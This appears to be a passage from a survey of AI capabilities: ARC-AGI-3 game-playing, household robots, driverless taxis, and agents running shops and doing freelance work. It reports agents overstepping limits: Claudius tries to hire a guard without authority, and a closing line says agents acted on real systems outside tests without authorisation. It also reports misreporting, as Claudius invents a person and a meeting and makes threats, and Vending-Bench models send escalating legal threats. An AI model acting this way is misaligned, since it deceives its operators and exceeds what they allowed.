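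Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award of 2026, for open-source entries in its competition, with a small open model that also wrote and ran Python. ARC Prize reports that the model played worse with the team's hand-made tools and better when left to improvise.

### What a model keeps between moves

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had done well at commercial games. It had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen image alone, won at the card game *Slay the Spire*, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Knowledge of existing games had misled GPT-5.5 in ARC-AGI-3, but it was an advantage in these commercial games, because a language model can draw on an enormous amount of writing about them. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the cut-off date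 of the model's training data, though writing about the original game probably helped.

OpenAI found another cause in ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again before each move. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

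OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Both settings were already part of OpenAI's ordinary products.

The loss of memory matters because a language model's weights are frozen, so it learns a game through in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes from what it has just read or noted. The model loses whatever it has found out about the game unless the harness passes that information back to it. This loss may at least partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept going back to Tetris and Frogger after it had found the right idea.

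Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In his reply, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that comparisons between companies would be less equal if each used its own settings, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

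ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September and published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game, but preserves only the thinking that the model chooses to write in its visible notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction when the record gets long.

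ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons. The scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score is for the setting "none". Keeping track of earlier play apparently mattered far more than the amount of reasoning before each move.

The Standard score is better for comparing different companies' models, and it also tests whether a model writes down useful information. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember their thinking from one move earlier. A test of how well a person learns a game would not normally erase that memory after every turn.

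### What Astra did

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In a game called s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms identified by their colour numbers. It also recorded the coordinates of their controls. In another game, wa30, one note gave the turn, Astra's position on the grid, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing. Opus 5 had already translated games into equations, including one for reflections, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser with information.

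In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had no computer to program and nothing to write on.

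ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels in the Provider Adapter runs at the highest reasoning setting. On average, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level.

The leading language models either fail to understand a game or, once they have understood it, play about as efficiently as people. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report published two months before the launch, ARC Prize was particularly optimistic that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. It also assumed that the count would continue to show a gap between them, because even a model that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. This is still true of programs that try everything.

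The comparison probably favors Astra somewhat. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games within a limited time, so players had little reason to save actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. A model can reason at length before every action without a penalty to its score. That reasoning is expensive. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

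### How new the games still were

The private games were new to Astra in that ARC Prize had not published them, but every developer has known since March what the games look like. By Chollet's standard, a situation is new only if the developers haven't met it either. A company could produce thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The technical paper describes this possibility and classes it as a form of overfitting, which means learning the test instead of the ability it is meant to measure.

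There is no proof that any company did so. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, and describes Witness, an independent test made up of Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored about the same as two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. The results are not direct evidence about Astra, which came out later, but they are a reason not to assume that gains on ARC-AGI-3 extend equally to other games.

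Even if developers trained Astra for the format, it still had to discover the rules of each private game while playing. KataGo could not adapt in this way to a new arrangement of stones. The result is strong evidence of in-context adaptation within one family of tasks.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It describes the benchmark as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful observation can be enough to establish a rule. This also makes it practical to write an exact simulator during play. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system that builds such simulators for ARC-AGI-3, acknowledges that the system would need significant extensions to handle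 chance or continuously varying quantities. A robot clearing a kitchen table would face both, and it would have no new level to signal that the task was complete.

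## Robots in homes and on roads

Clearing a kitchen table is harder for a computer than beating a grandmaster at chess, although most people can clear a table without thinking and very few can beat a grandmaster. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a member of IBM's team sat at the board and moved its pieces. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

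The usual explanation is that seeing and moving have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People use the older skills without effort and can't say how they do it, so a programmer has no method to write down. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, based a research programme on the same evolutionary history. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) points out that the first fish appeared about 550 million years ago, whereas expert knowledge is only a few hundred years old. He inferred that language and reasoning must be rather simple once a creature can move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive, so he argued that AI should start with sensing and acting. The title is his answer to people who listed things his robots couldn't do, since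 an elephant doesn't play chess either but its intelligence is still worth studying.

In the standard approach of the time, one part of a program turned camera images into a list of named objects, and another part reasoned about the list. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task. A robot that has to reach some bananas needs to know about boxes and heights, but one that has to decide whether they are rotten needs different information. He argued that "the world is its own best model", so he wanted robots to keep checking the world instead of a stored description.

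He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of the first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Herbert, a later robot, roamed the offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its parts did not send each other messages. The arm began to move when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs, and Toto built a map from landmarks and used it to find its way.

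These robots coped with real offices, where people moved around and nobody had listed the obstacles. But engineers wrote each behaviour by hand, and Herbert's arm needed 15 of them to find and pick up one kind of object. Brooks listed problems he still had to solve, including how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours and how to automate writing new ones. The programme stalled there as a route to general intelligence. It did lead to useful machines, and iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, though these can't take on a new household job.

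Audiences often told Brooks that if they changed some detail of a robot's surroundings, it would do the wrong thing. He called this interest in obscure cases "puzzlitis" and argued that handling cases that hardly ever arise makes a robot more complicated and less robust. His argument is reasonable for a robot that collects cans, but less so for a driverless taxi, because there are a great many kinds of rare events on the road and some are dangerous.

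### Why game methods work badly on robots

AlphaZero learned from self-play with an exact simulator and a fresh board for every game. A robot's engineers have neither.

Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. Whether a gripper can hold a wet plate depends on friction, how far its rubber pads give, and exactly where it touches the rim, and a small error in any of these can make the plate slip. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that even good simulators differ from reality in appearance and physics. It also reports that trained robots often fail when conditions such as the camera angle, the height of the table or the wording of the instruction differ from those in training.

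A robot's cameras show only part of a scene, and its own arm may hide the spill it is wiping. Its sensors are noisy, and its motors respond with a delay. *X2Real* (2026) gives these problems as reasons to test on real robots, but adds that the supply of robots and test sites limits the number of such tests.

Real trials are also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need

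4,900,000 / (60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 9.3 years

A hundred robots could do it in about five weeks, but someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) identifies this resetting, together with grading by people, as a bottleneck even for testing robots. It saves much of this labour by having one AI model look at the scene the last task left behind and invent a new task for it, while another model grades the attempt. The grading model agreed with people 90.7 percent of the time.

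Robot trials are expensive, so researchers often have to judge a robot on only a few. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark of 18 real tasks, allows ten trials per task. In about a third of such ten-trial tests, a robot with a true success rate of 50 percent would score either 30 percent or less or 70 percent or more by chance alone.

### How errors compound

Household jobs consist of many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a failure, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To complete them 90 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per step. The odds improve if the robot can recover from some failures, such as by picking up a cup it has dropped.

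Many robots learn by imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control, and training adjusts a neural network to produce the same actions in the same situations. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 why such a network can do much worse than its error rate suggests. The demonstrations cover only the situations that a competent person gets into. A mistake by the network can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

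Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while the robot is still in familiar situations, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, the robot never gets back on track, so a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possible losses gives at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The cost can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task, and Ross and Bagnell state the limit as εT². If the robot recovered at once from every mistake, the expected cost would be only εT, which is one wrong step on average when ε = 0.01 and T = 100. A robot that never recovers gets about 37 of those 100 steps wrong on average. This is below the limit of 50.5 given by εT(T + 1)/2, because that formula counts some losses twice.

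In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in which the learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and engineers add those corrections to the training data. Under suitable conditions, the total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. The method needs an expert who is willing to keep correcting the learner while it still performs badly.

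### A robot hand trained in simulation

In 2019, OpenAI avoided the shortage of real trials by training a robot entirely in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes a five-fingered hand that turned the faces of a real cube. OpenAI expected the simulator to be wrong, so it trained the network in many simulated worlds with different properties. If friction varies between worlds, for example, the network can't depend on one value. The researchers' method, automatic domain randomization, widened the range of worlds as training went on.

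The network also had a memory of recent events. Akkaya and colleagues saw clear signs that it was learning about its surroundings during use, which is a form of in-context adaptation.

OpenAI reported that its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 60 percent of trials when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20 percent when it took 26, the hardest case. An ordinary algorithm computed which face to turn, and in the best trials the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. The network had learned to handle only one object, but the result showed that a skill learned in an inaccurate simulator can carry over to a real machine if the training covers enough variation.

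Engineers still train robots in randomised simulations. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the company trained a low-level controller for its humanoid robot entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomised environments running in parallel. Simulation is probably better suited to balance and walking, where much of the physics concerns the robot's own body, than to handling all the different objects in a home.

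### One model for many robots

Since 2025, several companies have built general robot models, known as vision-language-action models. Engineers take a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots until it can produce motor commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one such family. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence has published more detail about when its models work in new situations and when they fail.

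Its model π0.5 ("pi 0.5") takes camera images and a request such as "place the dishes in the sink". It first writes the next small job, such as "pick up the cup", then computes a short series of movements for the arms, grippers and wheeled base. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. These made up only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web, and leaving out the data from other robots made the model clearly worse.

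Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50 percent. They report consistent success, but also trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind the robot's arm. In a separate experiment in mock homes, they varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. The version trained in 104 places did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. This is good evidence that a trained program can work in a new kitchen without further training. However, the tasks were familiar, and Physical Intelligence says the aim was to work in new settings, not to learn new skills.

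Its successor, π0.7, came closer to performing new skills. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When running the model, they could then ask for a fast, careful performance. The failed and clumsy attempts also include situations that a skilled demonstrator never gets into, so training on them may help with compounding errors.

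The most impressive test used a large two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no laundry-folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it folded T-shirts successfully 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators, folding shirts with this robot for the first time, did about as well. People demonstrating on a smaller robot had tilted the gripper, but Ai and colleagues noticed that the larger robot gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited its long arms.

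In another test, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5 percent of the time without guidance and 95 percent of the time when people guided it, so the people supplied much of the plan. Engineers can use such coaching to train a model that issues the instructions itself, but this takes another round of training, which the robot does not do on the spot.

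It is also unclear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer. But The Decoder points out that a public data set used in training shows a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar. The company concedes that with so much training data, nobody can be sure which tasks are new. ARC Prize could limit this problem by keeping its test games private, which isn't possible with ordinary kitchen tasks.

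*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a claim by the company Figure that its robots completed whole tasks in 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Counting whole tasks is a stricter measure than the share of steps completed. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 percent. The improvement is large, but Figure chose the tasks, and a household robot that fails at 44 percent of its jobs still needs a person nearby.

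### Testing robots at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the best outside evaluation of 2026. From 17 September to 28 October, it tested five robot models and three general-purpose language models in offices, homes, libraries, food courts and factories.

In one part, the systems got no training for the task. An evaluator made up a task using the objects at hand and wrote an instruction. Two systems then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator didn't know which systems they were. Across 5,699 such comparisons, no system had a success rate above 13 percent in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, or handling cloth. Overall, the systems completed 30.7 percent of the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4 percent of the hardest.

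Surprisingly, the language models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got further through the tasks than the robot models they were paired with, by 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points on average. Another language model, Grok 4.7, fell 7.5 points behind. General knowledge evidently helps a robot make progress. But Astra failed at most of what it tried, even though it had mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's harness. Its skill at learning the rules of unfamiliar games did not give it the ability to handle objects.

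In the other part, which included only the five robot models, each model received 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. Nguyen and colleagues then ran 25 trials. π0.5 completed 84 percent of trials on a single research arm and 93.6 percent on a two-armed robot. On a cheap arm, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did best, completing 82.4 percent. On a humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks even once.

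The two parts used different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of demonstrations exactly, but it is large enough to suggest that the training method carries over to new tasks much better than the finished program does. Results still varied widely by program and task. After the same number of demonstrations, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88 percent of trials. MolmoAct2 also got a laptop lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials, but fully shut in only seven.

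One of the study's researchers, Haoquan Fang, also appears to be the lead author of MolmoAct2, which ranked first among the robot models in the part without demonstrations. The blind comparisons reduce the risk of bias, and the success rates were too low to make any of the systems look good. The evaluation did not include π0.7.

Physical Intelligence sells its models in a way that fits these results. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites customers to upload their own data and train the company's latest models further for their own robots. A factory can justify recording 100 demonstrations of a job it will repeat all year, but a family is unlikely to record that many for every chore.

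### Driverless taxis

A self-driving taxi works in an open environment, but its physical task is simpler than a kitchen robot's. It has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything. Roads have lanes and traffic laws, and a car in difficulty can often stop.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers without a driver. Its service grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California alone had 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

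Waymo's cars operate only inside boundaries that the company sets. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars and 860 square kilometres of coverage in the San Francisco area, but only about 130 square kilometres in Houston (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). The company extends its coverage in steps, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Before it opens an area, it maps the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in detail, so the cars start with much of what a visiting driver has to learn on the way.

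The safety record within these limits is good. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the estimate is uncertain because there were few such crashes. The distance was too short to compare deaths, because American drivers cause little more than one death per 100 million miles. The comparison also doesn't cover roads that Waymo doesn't serve.

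People still help the cars from a distance. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked lane, it can send a request to a staff member, who gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. This works as long as few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and that the number of requests had caused delays.

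Liberal.gr reports that San Francisco's police and firefighters have occasionally had to deal with stalled cars, and that two federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Engineers can fix such a fault in the whole fleet with a software change, which is an advantage over teaching human drivers one at a time. But they have to find the fault first, because a car that wrongly passes a school bus does not learn from the mistake by itself.

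## Language-model agents running a shop and doing paid work

A household robot can fail just because a plate is slippery. A language-model agent doing office work avoids this problem because it sends messages, uses websites and writes files, and people can do any lifting. It still has to deal with customers, suppliers and vague requests, so its mistakes reveal more about judgement than a robot's do.

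### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, ran the experiment with Anthropic and restocked the shop. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in a harness, and the staff called it Claudius.

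Claudius had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose what to sell, and was not limited to snacks and drinks. It could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on the office messaging system, and email Andon Labs for physical help. It also emailed wholesalers, who were really Andon Labs employees. It kept notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

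Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It refused orders for sensitive items and started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. Another employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which led to a series of orders for metal cubes.

The cubes were also its most expensive mistake, because Claudius quoted prices without looking up what they cost and then sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

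Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One of them questioned the 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up about 99 percent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Its weights were frozen, so any lasting change in its behavior had to come from its notes or instructions.

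On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

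### The second phase

In December a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), described a better-run business. Claudius now used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a loss had become rare, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also changed the tools and instructions to address particular faults:

| Fault | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
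| Selling goods below cost | Claudius could always see what it had paid | No separate figure |
| Losing track of customers and orders | Software for recording both | No separate figure |
| Quoting prices and delivery times without checking | Instructions to research both before replying | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Giving discounts and free goods | A second agent as chief executive, later firmer instructions | After the second agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free goods by half, but refunds tripled |

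Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. It thinks the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, may have done more harm than good. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

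Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Customer behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks.

Several of these worked. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, and both agents were ready to accept until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, to have the votes of a whole section of the company. Claudius eventually announced a staff member called Mihir as the new chief executive.

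Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. Futurism reports that the agent in the newsroom started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. One of them, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says the store's owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large,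 unnecessary orders.

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. A trade blog's *When an AI agent opens a new store* put the shop's revenue so far at only $2,000. The shop was new, so this is weak evidence about whether it will ever make money. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, thought Luna could do each task separately but might lack something more strategic.

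### The simulated version

Andon Labs tried the same kind of business in a simulator before the office shop opened. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent emailed suppliers, and a language model wrote the suppliers' replies using information about real companies. A second agent filled the machine and collected the cash.

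The simulator used a formula to calculate how much customers bought. For each product, a language model set a normal price, a normal number of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −2. Raising the price by 10 percent, to $2.20, cuts sales by about 20 percent, to 8 cans. The simulator then adjusted sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of goods, and added random variation.

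Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock over five runs. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its shortest run. It assumed an order had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date, though the goods could come later that day, and it failed when it tried to fill the machine. It then declared the business closed, and when the simulator kept charging $2 a day, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

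Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and rarely recovered, although they only had to wait or check the stock again. One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, so it omitted much of what caused trouble in the real shop, where customers asked for discounts, lied about a vote and proposed an illegal onion contract. An agent could do well in the simulation by keeping good records and responding sensibly to sales figures, but those skills would not have protected Claudius from customers like these.

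A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. *AutoVend* (2026) describes another simulated vending business. It points out that Vending-Bench covers only one machine, and it tests how agents perform as the business grows.

Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives Claude Opus 5's average balance as $11,182, a record at the time. That is about 18 percent of the estimate, which was calculated rather than measured from human play. Progress has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it.

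### Freelance projects

Running a few shops can't show how well agents would do other jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

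An agent receives the client's written brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Across all the agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the results, missing parts in 35.7 percent, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent (a result could have more than one fault). One incomplete video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, images such as logos, written reports, and interactive charts.

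The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8 percent. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top score in July at 16.1 percent.

Part of the rise came from a better harness. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had this harness, so the gap between them is better evidence of progress in the models. The comparison still isn't exact, because Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

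Clients would still have rejected about five out of six of Fable 5's results. One project required a bathroom design with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and didn't match the picture.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to test whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. To catch a fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and today's agents are weak at this kind of work. A short program can determine who has won a chess game, but checking these projects takes some of the same skill as producing them, so developers can't easily let agents practise millions of times against a reliable score.

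The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in such tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions. The objection is strong, since Claudius had most of its trouble with people who kept changing their requests.

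### Time horizons and the price of reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

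Here h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success, and b describes how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success. Both horizons measure task length by how long a person takes, and the agent may need much more or less time.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent therefore meant choosing tasks less than a tenth as long. Even on 27-minute tasks, the agent could be expected to fail about one time in five.

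The two figures imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90 percent and 7 seconds at 99 percent. These extrapolations show how steep the curve is, but few tasks in the set are short enough to test them.

If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and had an even chance of working 289 minutes without one, it would have an 80 percent chance of working about 93 minutes without one. Opus 4.5's figure at 80 percent is only 27 minutes, which suggests that some tasks are hard for it even though people finish them quickly.

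The Remote Labor Index provides more direct evidence of this. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the index's freelance projects and found that agents did not succeed less often on projects that took professionals longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A horizon of nearly five hours on METR's tasks therefore does not mean that an agent has an even chance of completing any five-hour job. This matters for forecasts of general AI that extrapolate the trend in time horizons.

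METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models of 2026 have reached that range. Few of the tasks are that long. If an agent completes most of them, METR can't tell from the data at what task length the agent's success rate would fall to 50 percent, and small changes in the results or the fitted curve can move the estimate by many hours.

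### Large software projects

Some agents have nevertheless finished very large projects. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A port of this size involves a huge number of decisions that have to fit together, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that agents lose track of anything longer than a short task.

A port is also unusually easy to check. The new program should do what the old one does, automated tests can find many of the differences, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. When running the shop, Claudius had no earlier version to copy, couldn't test whether a customer was telling the truth, and couldn't take back a tungsten cube after selling it at a loss.

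During tests in 2026, agents also acted on real systems outside the tests without authorisation, so competence shown in tests does carry over to the open world.

### Why the agents fail

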